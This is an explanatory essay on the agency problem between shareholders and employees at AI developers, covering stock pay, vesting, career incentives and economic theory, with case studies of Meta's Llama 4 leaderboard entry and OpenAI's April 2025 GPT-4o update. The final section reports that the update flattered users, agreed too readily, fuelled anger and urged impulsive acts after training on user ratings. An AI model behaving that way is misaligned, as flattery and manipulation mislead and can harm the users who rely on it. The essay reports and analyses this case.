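# Pay, careers and long-term reputational risk: the agency problem between shareholders and employees at AI developers

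## Shareholders, employees and stock pay at AI developers

An engineer at an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) has to get a new model ready by a fixed date. The one remaining test would take two more weeks and checks whether users can get the model to reveal personal details from the documents it was trained on. If the engineer skips the test, the model ships on time, and the launch counts in the engineer's favour when managers next decide bonuses and promotions. Two years later, a journalist may discover that the model does reveal such details. Some customers leave and the company's shares fall. By then the engineer may have been promoted or joined a competitor.

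The engineer gains from the shortcut within months, while shareholders bear most of the loss years later. Companies of every kind face this conflict, and many respond by paying staff partly in shares, so that employees also lose money when the company's value drops. AI developers do this on an unusually large scale. Whether such pay makes employees care about the company's reputation several years ahead depends a good deal on its terms, above all on when employees may sell their shares.

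### The agency problem

Economists have a standard vocabulary for the conflict. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something on the principal's behalf and hands over some power to decide. If both look after their own interests, they reasoned, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. An agency problem is the loss that arises because the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. In the case of the skipped test, the shareholders are the principals and the engineer is an agent. (The word here means a person. "AI agents" are software that carries out tasks with little supervision, though Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the same economic theory to them.)

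Jensen and Meckling split the cost of such a relationship into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, such as a second team that checks the first team's tests. The agent may spend something on bonding, which means giving the principal a guarantee. An engineer might, for example, document every test and sign for the result. Any remaining damage is the residual loss. Shareholders care about the sum of the three, so it can make sense for them to tolerate some shortcuts, because catching every one might cost more than the shortcuts themselves.

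*Theory of the Firm* analyses only owners and top managers. It notes that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, but that the lower levels are harder to analyse because contracts there vary more and specify less. At an AI developer, several agency relationships lie between the shareholders and the engineer. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint executives, who hire managers, who direct the engineer's work. The manager is best placed to notice a missing test, but the manager's bonus may depend on the same launch date as the engineer's. Applying the theory to employees below the top executives is therefore a reasonable extension of Jensen and Meckling's analysis, though they did not develop it themselves.

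Economists call an agent's choice a hidden action when the principal cannot observe it. The principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck. Suppose engineers skip a test that would have uncovered a serious fault in one model out of twenty. Then nineteen out of twenty engineers who skip it deliver early and face no consequences, and their managers see only that the work was early. Even in the twentieth case, the managers may struggle to tell whether the test was skipped, whether it was done carelessly, or whether no test available at the time would have found the fault.

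Closer supervision helps up to a point. Software can record whether a test ran, but it is much harder to record whether the engineer picked an easy version of it, or thought of a new risk and decided not to look. Judging that takes roughly the engineer's own knowledge of the model, and people with that knowledge are scarce, expensive and busy building models themselves. A company with thousands of specialists would need something like the same number again to supervise them, and those supervisors would need supervision too. Written rules help, but only with risks that somebody foresaw when writing them. Kolt names incentive design, monitoring and enforcement as the conventional remedies for agency problems. Enforcement needs proof of what the agent did, which is hard to get when the action is hidden. Companies therefore have to rely heavily on incentives, and at AI developers a large part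 of the incentive is stock.

### Forms of stock pay

Stock pay is pay in shares, in rights to receive shares, or in rights to buy them at a set price. Large technology companies mostly use restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise to deliver one share once the employee has met stated conditions, usually a period of continued employment. The employee pays nothing for an RSU, which is worth as much as the share. Unlisted companies often add a second condition, such as a stock-market listing, because employees would otherwise owe tax on shares they cannot sell.

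An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. Somebody with an option to buy at $3 can pay $3 for a share that trades at $83 and keep the difference. If the share falls below $3, the holder does not buy. The holder therefore gets all of any rise above the set price without bearing any of the fall below it.

For years OpenAI had no ordinary shares to give employees, because it ran its business through a company controlled by a non-profit, with a cap on what investors could earn. It instead gave them profit participation units, which were claims on part of the company's future profits. Employees could sell these to investors from time to time, much like shares. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit, and replaced the units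 with ordinary stock.

Employees come to own a stock grant in instalments, a process called vesting that traditionally takes four years. An employee who leaves keeps only the vested part. Many companies also set a cliff, an initial period of employment during which nothing vests. The cliff is traditionally one year, though some AI developers have shortened or dropped it. Under a one-year cliff, an employee who resigns in the eleventh month leaves with no stock.

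Employees must still sell their vested shares to get cash. Shares in an unlisted company have no public market, so employees usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors. Once a company lists, its shares trade every day, but a lock-up bars insiders from selling for a while. Lock-ups can be partial. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day at Anthropic's listing.

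These terms set an employee's horizon, which is how far into the future the employee's actions today affect his or her own gains and losses. Career incentives are the rewards for looking good to current and potential employers, such as promotions, bonuses and outside offers, and they mostly have a short horizon. Stock can lengthen an employee's horizon, but only for as long as the employee holds the stock or is waiting to receive it.

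### How much stock employees hold

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is about $6 billion for the year, and Fore puts stock pay at 46.2% of revenue. Google's staff received about a sixth as much, roughly $250,000 each in today's money, around the time the company went public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no equity in the company as of February 2026, whereas research on stock pay mostly concerns chief executives who hold a lot of stock.

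Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with about 5,300 employees at the last count in September. News reports valued the employees' equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is one year's pay. The Anthropic figure covers several years of grants, valued at a share price far higher than when many of them were made.

Anthropic's final prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, calculated that figure by multiplying the total number of shares by the IPO price of $83. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the same pool was worth more than $270 billion, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

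Fore describes the $232 billion as wealth that employees now hold, but the figure includes the RSUs, which had not yet met their employment condition on the day of the listing. At $83 a share, the RSUs make up about $85 billion of the total, and employees who resign stand to lose their part of it. Option holders also have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to buy their shares, or $5.2 billion in all, and then pay tax. However, the total omits any shares that employees already own outright.

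The average is also a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer holds. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and 600 early employees more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, puts at least 400 above $100 million. If the Hill.com model is about right, nearly half of the staff have less than $10 million, and the early hires pull the average up to $44 million. The smaller holdings are still a great deal to have in an employer's shares, but using the average to judge what a typical employee stands to lose would overstate it several times over.

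Reports of Anthropic's total value differ by far more than its share price changed over the day. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, while Cameron gives $1.27 trillion at the same price. The gap comes from different share counts, which can be found by dividing each value by its share price. The lowest value below is based on *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company.

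| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Number of shares this implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | about $1.1 trillion | 13.3 billion | Calculated from Amazon's stake in Lichtenberg |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion | Fore, on Anthropic |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.27 trillion | 13.1 billion | Cameron |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion | ABC News |

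The smaller count seems to be the shares that exist today, and the larger one probably adds shares the company may still have to issue. Adding the employees' 2.8 billion shares and the roughly 1.5 billion that Amazon would receive if it converted all its loan notes brings 13.3 billion up to about 17.6 billion. Cameron's article seems to mix the two counts. It reports that the company's value fell from over $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion within the day, although the shares closed only 13% below their opening price of $111.50.

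The larger share count is the right denominator for the employees' stake because it includes shares they have yet to receive. On that basis, their options and RSUs amount to about 16% of Anthropic. Dividing $232 billion by $1.1 trillion would give 21%, which overstates their stake.

### Who the shareholders are

At listed conglomerates such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, investment and pension funds hold much of the stock on behalf of savers, while the founders keep most of the votes. Engineers who work on Google's AI models receive Alphabet shares. The share price depends heavily on search, advertising and cloud computing, so a scandal over one model may barely move it.

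OpenAI is still unlisted and plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. After its October 2025 conversion, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. Later sales of new shares will have lowered those percentages.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%. Lichtenberg notes that neither stake carries votes, and that both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing ones. The 980 million shares offered in the listing are only about 7% of all existing shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several share classes that divide control between the co-founders and a trust that has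 no financial stake.

Shareholders are a mixed group at all of these companies, and at OpenAI and Anthropic employees make up a sizeable part of it. An engineer with stock is both an agent of the shareholders and a part-owner, though each engineer's stake is tiny.

### Reputational loss

Reputational loss is the fall in a company's value, beyond fines and damages, that occurs because customers, investors, business partners or staff trust it less. Suppose a company's market value drops by $10 billion after news that its model reveals personal details, and investors expect fines and compensation of $3 billion. The remaining $7 billion is the reputational loss. The trust of business partners can matter as much as that of customers. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.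 Those sales depend partly on the trust of these three companies.

It may also matter who is harmed. Second-party harm affects people who deal with the company, such as customers and investors. Third-party harm affects people who do not, such as strangers whose personal details the model reveals. Unlike customers, these strangers cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Most of the delay is between the shortcut and its discovery. A fault in a model may surface only after many people have used it in ways its makers did not try, and someone then has to trace the harm back to the company. Once the news is out, a listed company's share price can fall within hours because traders expect the company to lose sales. The sales themselves fall more slowly, as contracts come up for renewal. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so its owners and staff may learn the size of the loss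 only at the next funding round or tender offer.

In two years, the engineer who skipped the test could have collected two annual bonuses and vested half of a four-year grant. At a listed company, once any lock-up had ended, the engineer could have sold all those shares before the journalist's story appeared.

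## Working out what a shortcut pays an employee and costs the shareholders

The engineer who is tempted to skip the two-week test has two amounts to compare. One is what an earlier launch would do for her career, and the other is what a later scandal might take off the value of her stock. Three numbers multiplied together give the second amount:

*expected loss = added chance of a scandal × share of company value lost × value of the stock she will still hold when the scandal breaks*

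"Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, so a 1% chance of losing $100 counts as a loss of $1. The stock in the formula includes unvested shares.

### The sums for one skipped test

The figures in this example are invented. The company is worth $1 trillion. Skipping the test raises the engineer's chance of a promotion by 20 percentage points, and the promotion is worth $1 million to her, so she gains $200,000 on average. Skipping it also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a scandal that would cut the company's value by 5%, or $50 billion.

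Shareholders' expected loss is therefore 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million. Launching two weeks sooner earns them perhaps $20 million, so their net loss is $230 million, more than a thousand times what the engineer gains. They would happily pay her $200,000 to run the test if they could tell whether she had run it properly.

Suppose she holds $4 million of stock. Her own expected loss is 0.5% of 5% of $4 million, or $1,000, so she is still $199,000 ahead. (The earlier launch also adds a negligible amount, about $80, to the value of her stock.) Stock alone would deter her only if she held $800 million of it. A $4 million stake deters only shortcuts that raise her chance of promotion by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

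The company's size does not affect her side of the sum, because all that matters to her is the percentage it loses. The same percentages can therefore be applied to real stakes, such as the $44 million average at Anthropic. The company's founders have about $20 billion each, according to Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*

| Stock at the time of the scandal | Expected loss from skipping the test |
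|---|---|
| $4 million (the engineer in the example) | $1,000 |
| $44 million (average Anthropic employee, without the founders) | $11,000 |
| $100 million (598 Anthropic employees have at least this much) | $25,000 |
| $800 million | $200,000 |
| $20 billion (an Anthropic founder) | $5 million |

Of the Anthropic stakes in the table, only a founder's is large enough for the possible loss to outweigh a $200,000 gain. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would keep $4 billion, which still puts $1 million at risk. Research on chief executives with large holdings may therefore apply fairly well to founders like these but poorly to engineers.

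An engineer's expected loss also shrinks as she sells shares. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. An engineer with an average stake who sells as much as possible both times keeps about $24 million in shares, and her expected loss drops from $11,000 to about $6,000.

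The answer depends heavily on the true percentages, which nobody knows. If the scandal would cost the company half its value instead of 5%, a stake of $80 million would deter her. If skipping the test also added 5 points to the chance of a scandal instead of 0.5, she would need only $8 million, which many employees of AI developers have. Stock can therefore discourage gambles that plainly endanger the whole company, but it does little to discourage ordinary shortcuts, each of which adds a small risk of a moderate loss.

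### The free-rider problem

The company could address this by giving employees more stock, but it would soon run out. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 1,250 stakes of $800 million each would use up all the stock and leave nothing for investors.

Stock pay is a weak incentive because so many people share the result. Suppose employees together own 16% of the company, roughly the stake that Anthropic's employees have in options and RSUs. As a group, they expect to lose $40 million from the skipped test, far more than the $200,000 the engineer gains by skipping it, so they would want her to run it. But she keeps the whole gain and bears only $1,000 of the group's expected loss. Economists call this free riding. Each member of a team leaves work to the others because most of the benefit of their own effort would go to the rest of the team.

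Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the problem for any group whose members share what they produce. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, attribute the problem to the requirement that the members' shares add up to the team's total output. An employee takes full account of her effect on that output only if her pay rises by a dollar whenever the output rises by a dollar. Paying two employees this way would take two dollars for each extra dollar of output, and paying 5,000 employees would take $5,000.

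An outside owner can avoid this problem. If the result is poor, every member of the team loses pay and the owner keeps the money, so each member can face the full cost of a bad result without the others gaining from it. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members. But in the running example, the penalty would have to be $40 million per person, because 0.5% of $40 million is $200,000. Imposing it on 5,000 employees would raise $200 billion after a scandal that cost $50 billion. Most employees do not have $40 million, and nearly all of those who paid would have done nothing wrong.

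Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmström's solution does not generally work when team members are risk-averse. Among schemes that pay out everything to the team, the one that worked in the widest range of cases was what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when the result is bad. An AI developer would probably struggle to hire scarce researchers on those terms.

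Stock also exposes employees to a great deal of risk that has nothing to do with their own work. By 23 November 2026, four days after the listing, Anthropic's shares had slipped from $97.17 to around $88, as Fore reports. That took about $4.9 million off an average stake, over 400 times the $11,000 that skipping the test would cost its holder on average. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gave a formula for how far pay should depend on results when a single employee does a single task. The best share of the result to pay her is

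*α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)*

where *r* is her dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the result, and *c″* measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome to her. With no luck, α is 1 and she bears the full consequences of her work. The more luck there is, the smaller the share should be, because the company has to pay her extra for bearing the risk. For a single engineer, a company's share price is almost all luck.

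### Career concerns

The $200,000 is what the engineer gains, outside any contract, from impressing her managers and other employers with a punctual launch. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) set out the standard model of such career concerns. In the model, an employee's output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they use it to estimate her ability and set her later pay. Extra effort now therefore raises her future pay even if nobody has promised her a bonus.

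Employers know that everybody has this reason to work hard, and they allow for it when they judge output, so they aren't fooled. Employees keep working hard anyway, because one who eases off looks less able than she is. Holmström compared this to a rat race.

His model is about effort, but it extends to shortcuts, since skipping a test also improves the output that employers see, and they cannot see that the test was skipped. Suppose a hundred engineers each skip one test like the one in the example. Managers come to regard early launches as normal, so nobody stands out for launching early, and an engineer who runs every test looks slow. The promotions go to much the same people as before, but each engineer's $4 million of stock has lost about $100,000 in expected value.

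Career concerns are strongest when employers know little about a person. If their initial uncertainty about her ability is about as large as the uncertainty that chance adds to one project's result, her first project counts for half of their new estimate, while her tenth counts for only an eleventh. Junior engineers therefore have the most to gain from an impressive launch, and they usually own the least stock. Career concerns last longer if ability changes over time, because old results then go out of date. This probably happens in AI research, where methods change so fast that success with one generation of models is limited evidence of skill with the next.

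The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that concern for their reputations would often be enough to make managers act efficiently. Holmström found this true only under narrow assumptions. Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected errors in the mathematics, which left the results qualitatively the same. An employee cares about the return on her own skills and reputation, while shareholders care about the company's financial return, and the two may have little to do with each other. Career concerns help shareholders when what impresses employers also makes the company more valuable. Every employer in the industry can see when a model launched, but hardly anyone outside the team can tell how carefully the team tested it.

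These incentives can be stronger inside a company than in the open market, because employees know exactly whom they have to impress. Holmström observed that just changing the indicators that managers watch can have a large effect on behaviour, even with modest bonuses or none. He also suggested basing raises and promotions partly on seniority to weaken career incentives that have become too strong or too short-sighted. An AI developer that did this might lose its best young researchers to competitors.

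### Leaving before the harm shows

Competition for staff adds to the problem. In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2013) studied companies that compete for talented managers whose projects carry long-term risks. When managers cannot change employers, companies gradually learn who is good and can also protect the less able ones from large losses of income. This protection is no longer possible when managers can move, because the able ones leave for better offers. Managers who dislike risk then switch employers, or take risks that affect everyone at once, to delay the discovery of their true quality. As a result, companies pay for short-term performance and long-term risks build up. The three trace the problem to managers' chance to move on before a risk materialises (*Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014).

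They had the financial crisis in mind, and bank executives differ from engineers in several ways. For example, an executive may control a whole portfolio, while an engineer usually works on one part of a model alongside many others. But the mechanism still applies to engineers. If an engineer joins a competitor after a year and sells her shares, the last number in the formula is zero, and so is her expected loss. If her new employer pays her in stock and gains customers who leave the old one, she may even profit slightly from the scandal. Her record will still include a successful launch, because nothing had gone wrong when she left.

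### Rewarding what managers can measure

A company can also reduce what an employee gains from a shortcut. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines jobs that combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover.

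When two tasks compete for the same hours, an employee puts her next hour into whichever task pays more for it. If one task earns a bonus and nobody can measure the other, she puts all her effort into the first. Without the bonus, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as her employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom therefore found that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if one task can be measured perfectly, provided that the other task is essential and people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worth paying, though a smaller one than if the measured task were the whole job.

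In his Nobel lecture, Holmström applied the model to a choice similar to the engineer's, between making sales and looking after the company's reputation. A company can count sales exactly. Customer feedback is some guide to reputation, but unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones, and important customers may not respond at all. At an AI developer, launch dates and benchmark scores take the place of sales.

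In a variant of the model, the employee can raise the measured result either through useful work or through manipulation that is worth nothing to the company, and a strong bonus encourages both. Similarly, an AI team can raise a benchmark score by improving its AI system or by tuning it to the questions in the benchmark. In an extreme case from Atlanta, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They found that 178 teachers and principals were involved in correcting pupils' answers, and those responsible blamed pressure to perform. The case cannot show how much of the cheating the incentives caused.

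Better evidence for the theory comes from how companies pay salespeople. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on American electronics manufacturers, some of which sold through independent agents on commission and others through their own employees. The best predictor of the choice was how hard it was to measure one person's sales. When measurement was hard, companies tended to use employees, who were on fixed wages. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast between franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales revenue before costs, and the managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no performance pay. Holmström and Milgrom explain the difference by ownership. A franchisee bears the whole loss if her restaurant's value declines, so strong sales incentives don't lead her to neglect that value. An engineer with $4 million of stock in a $1 trillion company is legally an owner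 too, but she owns only 0.0004% of it, so her incentives are much closer to those of the salaried restaurant manager.

In the running example, the multitask result suggests cutting the reward for speed. If managers gave punctuality half as much weight, skipping the test would raise the employee's chance of promotion by 10 percentage points instead of 20, and her gain would fall by $100,000. It would take another $400 million in stock to have the same effect. Rewarding speed less would slow launches, and it can only partly remove the incentive to skip the test, since competitors may still reward fast launches with job offers.

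An AI developer could also split the work. Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and put the rest into another job with weak ones. One engineer could handle the launch, while a colleague whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch date does the testing. This removes the direct conflict, as long as the tester can find out what the model does without relying on the launch team and has the authority to delay a release.

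### When employees are too cautious

Some tests are not worth the delay to shareholders. In the example, a two-week delay costs them $20 million, which is 0.04% of the $50 billion that a scandal would cost. They therefore gain from a two-week test only if it lowers the chance of a scandal by more than 0.04 percentage points. The test that the engineer skipped would have lowered it by 0.5 points. A second two-week test that lowered it by another 0.01 points would save them an expected $5 million and cost them $20 million, so they would want her to launch without it. An engineer who expects blame for any scandal, and no credit for the time she saves, may run it anyway.

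Career concerns can also make managers too cautious. The second half of Holmström's 1999 paper treats an investment decision as a test of the manager who makes it. Suppose employers think there is a 50% chance that she is talented, and that a project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under anyone else. If it succeeds, their estimate rises to 67%. If it fails, the estimate drops to 25%. The overall chance of success is 60%, so their estimate stays at 50% on average, but the project puts her reputation at risk. If she dislikes risk, she will prefer to report that she found no project worth doing, and her employer cannot prove otherwise.

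Holmström also considered a harder case, in which the manager cannot show her employer how promising a project is. In his example, even a manager who does not mind risk invests in nothing. He thought the real problem was probably milder, partly because the rewards for being seen as a star can make managers willing to gamble on becoming one. The huge offers that top AI researchers receive suggest that this incentive exists at AI developers.

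Employees have a further reason for caution if their wealth is concentrated in the company. Suppose a decision has an even chance of raising the company's value by 60% or cutting it by 50%. The company gains 5% on average, so shareholders with many other investments would accept. An employee with all her wealth in the company might well refuse. If she cares about proportional changes in her wealth, so that halving it is as bad as doubling it is good, this gamble is as bad for her as losing 11% of her wealth for certain. However, executives and founders make decisions on this scale, and an individual engineer rarely faces one.

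Options are a possible remedy because their holders do not share in losses below the exercise price. Holmström raised the idea without working it out. Options would do little at Anthropic, where the average one lets an employee buy at $2.91 a share. The stock would have to fall by about 97% from its offer price before the protection began to matter, and until then the options would gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

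The same employee can make both kinds of mistake. Fear of blame makes her careful about risks that her managers can see and trace to her, such as approving a launch against written advice. But she won't be blamed for quietly skipping a test unless somebody finds out, and by then she may have left the company.

### What the example leaves out

These sums cover only the effect of stock, but an engineer has other reasons to run the test, such as the threat of dismissal. Suppose half of her $4 million has yet to vest, and there is a 10% chance that her manager checks the records within weeks and dismisses her. That adds $200,000 to her expected loss, as much as she gains from the shortcut. This threat is a far stronger deterrent than the stock's exposure to a scandal because she would bear the whole penalty herself, and soon. Penalties written into the pay contract can have a similar effect,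 but like dismissal, they depend on somebody finding out what she did.

Many engineers would run the test even if it reduced their bonus and nobody would ever discover that they had skipped it, because they do not want to expose strangers' personal details. The economic models leave some room for this, since Holmström allows for employees who feel a moral dislike of manipulating results. If other researchers learn that the engineer released a model without a basic privacy test, some of them may not want to work with her, so concern for her career also gives her a reason to act in the shareholders' interest. Owning stock may also influence staff in ways that this arithmetic leaves out, for example by making them feel responsible for the company, but that effect would have to be measured.

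The $250 million also excludes harm to the people whose details the model reveals, except to the extent that the harm lowers the company's value.

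## Finding decisions where employees traded reputation for quick results

The figures in the invented example show that shareholders would have wanted the test, but real decisions come without such figures. Outsiders usually learn only that a company released something and later regretted it. This does not show that employees put their careers first, because shareholders may have wanted the early release just as much.

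### The approval test

To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask whether the shareholders would have approved the decision if they had known what the employee knew at the time. If not, there is an agency problem, and different pay might help. If they would have, the fault lies in what the shareholders or the company's leaders wanted, and more stock would not have changed the employee's mind and might have made her more eager to go ahead.

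The decision has to be judged by what the engineer knew when she made it, because outcomes are a poor guide. Shareholders in the example wanted the first test and would have been happy to skip the second, but if a scandal followed either omission, newspapers would print the same story about a skipped test. Anyone who works backwards from scandals will blame some sensible decisions and miss most of the bad ones, because most engineers who skip a worthwhile test never cause a scandal.

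It also matters who made the decision. If engineers report their doubts and an executive releases the model anyway, the engineers have hidden nothing. The executive may still have acted against the shareholders' interests, but that agency problem is between shareholders and executives, and changing the engineers' pay will not solve it.

An employee who gained from a decision may have had other reasons for it or simply made a mistake. A claim about motive therefore needs separate evidence, such as a message, a first-hand account or a written rule for bonuses.

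### Meta's leaderboard entry

Meta released two models of its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard that scores models from visitors' votes between two unnamed models' answers to their requests. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. The fine print added that Meta had optimised the experimental version for conversation, according to a report by The Verge reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

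LMArena objected within three days, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and promised to rank the public version as well (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). AINews reported that the public version did worse than several older competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Some critics also accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied this in a statement carried by VentureBeat. He attributed the complaints about quality to early problems that arose because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready.

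Meta had also privately tested many versions on the leaderboard. LMArena let some companies test several versions at once and publish only the result they liked best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard in the weeks before the launch, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard in the same quarter.

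Picking the best of several results raises the published score even if the models are all equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so choosing among them can raise the score more. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta that felt the leaderboard had treated it unfairly. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not say how much selection added to Meta's score of 1417.

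Shareholders who knew all this would probably have approved of the private testing. LMArena allowed it, and because competitors did it, a company that held back would have looked weaker than it was. Companies face the same rat race that Holmström described among employees.

Shareholders had less reason to approve of Meta advertising the score of a model that nobody could download. Thousands of developers were about to try the public version and were almost certain to notice the difference quickly. In return, Meta got a few days near the top of a leaderboard. Fortune (2025) reported in August that analysts thought Meta's investors mainly wanted better products that would hold users' attention and sell more advertising, which a leaderboard score does not provide.

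The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a Financial Times interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. LeCun said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the most important shareholder because his votes control Meta, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

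However, LeCun was not a close witness. He had been involved in almost none of Meta's work on language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to found his own company after falling out with the new leadership. Zuckerberg may also have been angrier about the criticism or the model's weakness than about the choice of version. Senior executives also blamed the same team for slow progress on Behemoth, a larger model that Meta had postponed from June to the autumn or later, according to a May article in Fortune (2025) that cites the Wall Street Journal.

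In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and put him in charge of Meta's AI work. Wang reorganised that work over the summer and closed at least one team. A year later Meta had produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Meta's most credible model so far. The reorganisation is weak evidence about the leaderboard entry, because a slow and disappointing model would have been reason enough to reorganise.

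The entry probably fails the approval test, but the evidence is weak. None of these accounts names the person who chose the version or explains how Meta set the team's bonuses. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, so the team may not have hidden anything from the managers who approved the text.

The timing also differs from that of the skipped privacy test. Meta was embarrassed within days, and on LeCun's account the team suffered for it within months, while most of its members still worked there. Even an employee who looked only a year ahead had good reason to avoid this, so longer-term stock would have added little. A rule that the company may advertise only the scores of models it actually releases would have prevented the problem at almost no cost.

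### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the withdrawal.

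OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that using these ratings, together with several other changes, had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

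Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

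Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun measuring usage in detail in early 2023, when some colleagues still asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

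This resembles the multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever nobody can measure. But the article describes metrics for the product, and bonuses may not have depended on them. It does not show that any employee pushed for the release to earn more.

Whether shareholders would have approved the launch depends partly on what the decision-makers had been told. The company's post-mortem describes the launch as a company decision, made knowing that some testers had doubts. If so, staff did not hide a risk from their leaders. Shareholders who saw the same good test results, happy users and vague complaint about tone might well have launched too.

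The two accounts differ on how vague the complaint was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had been more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's manner, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that discussion never reached the people who decided on the release, information was lost between staff and leaders, and the case looks more like an agency problem. If it did reach them, they chose to release anyway. The Slack messages and the minutes of the launch meeting would show which happened.

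It was also unclear whose approval counted, because the non-profit still controlled OpenAI in April 2025. Investors who wanted more users could have approved the update while directors with a duty to the non-profit's mission rejected it.

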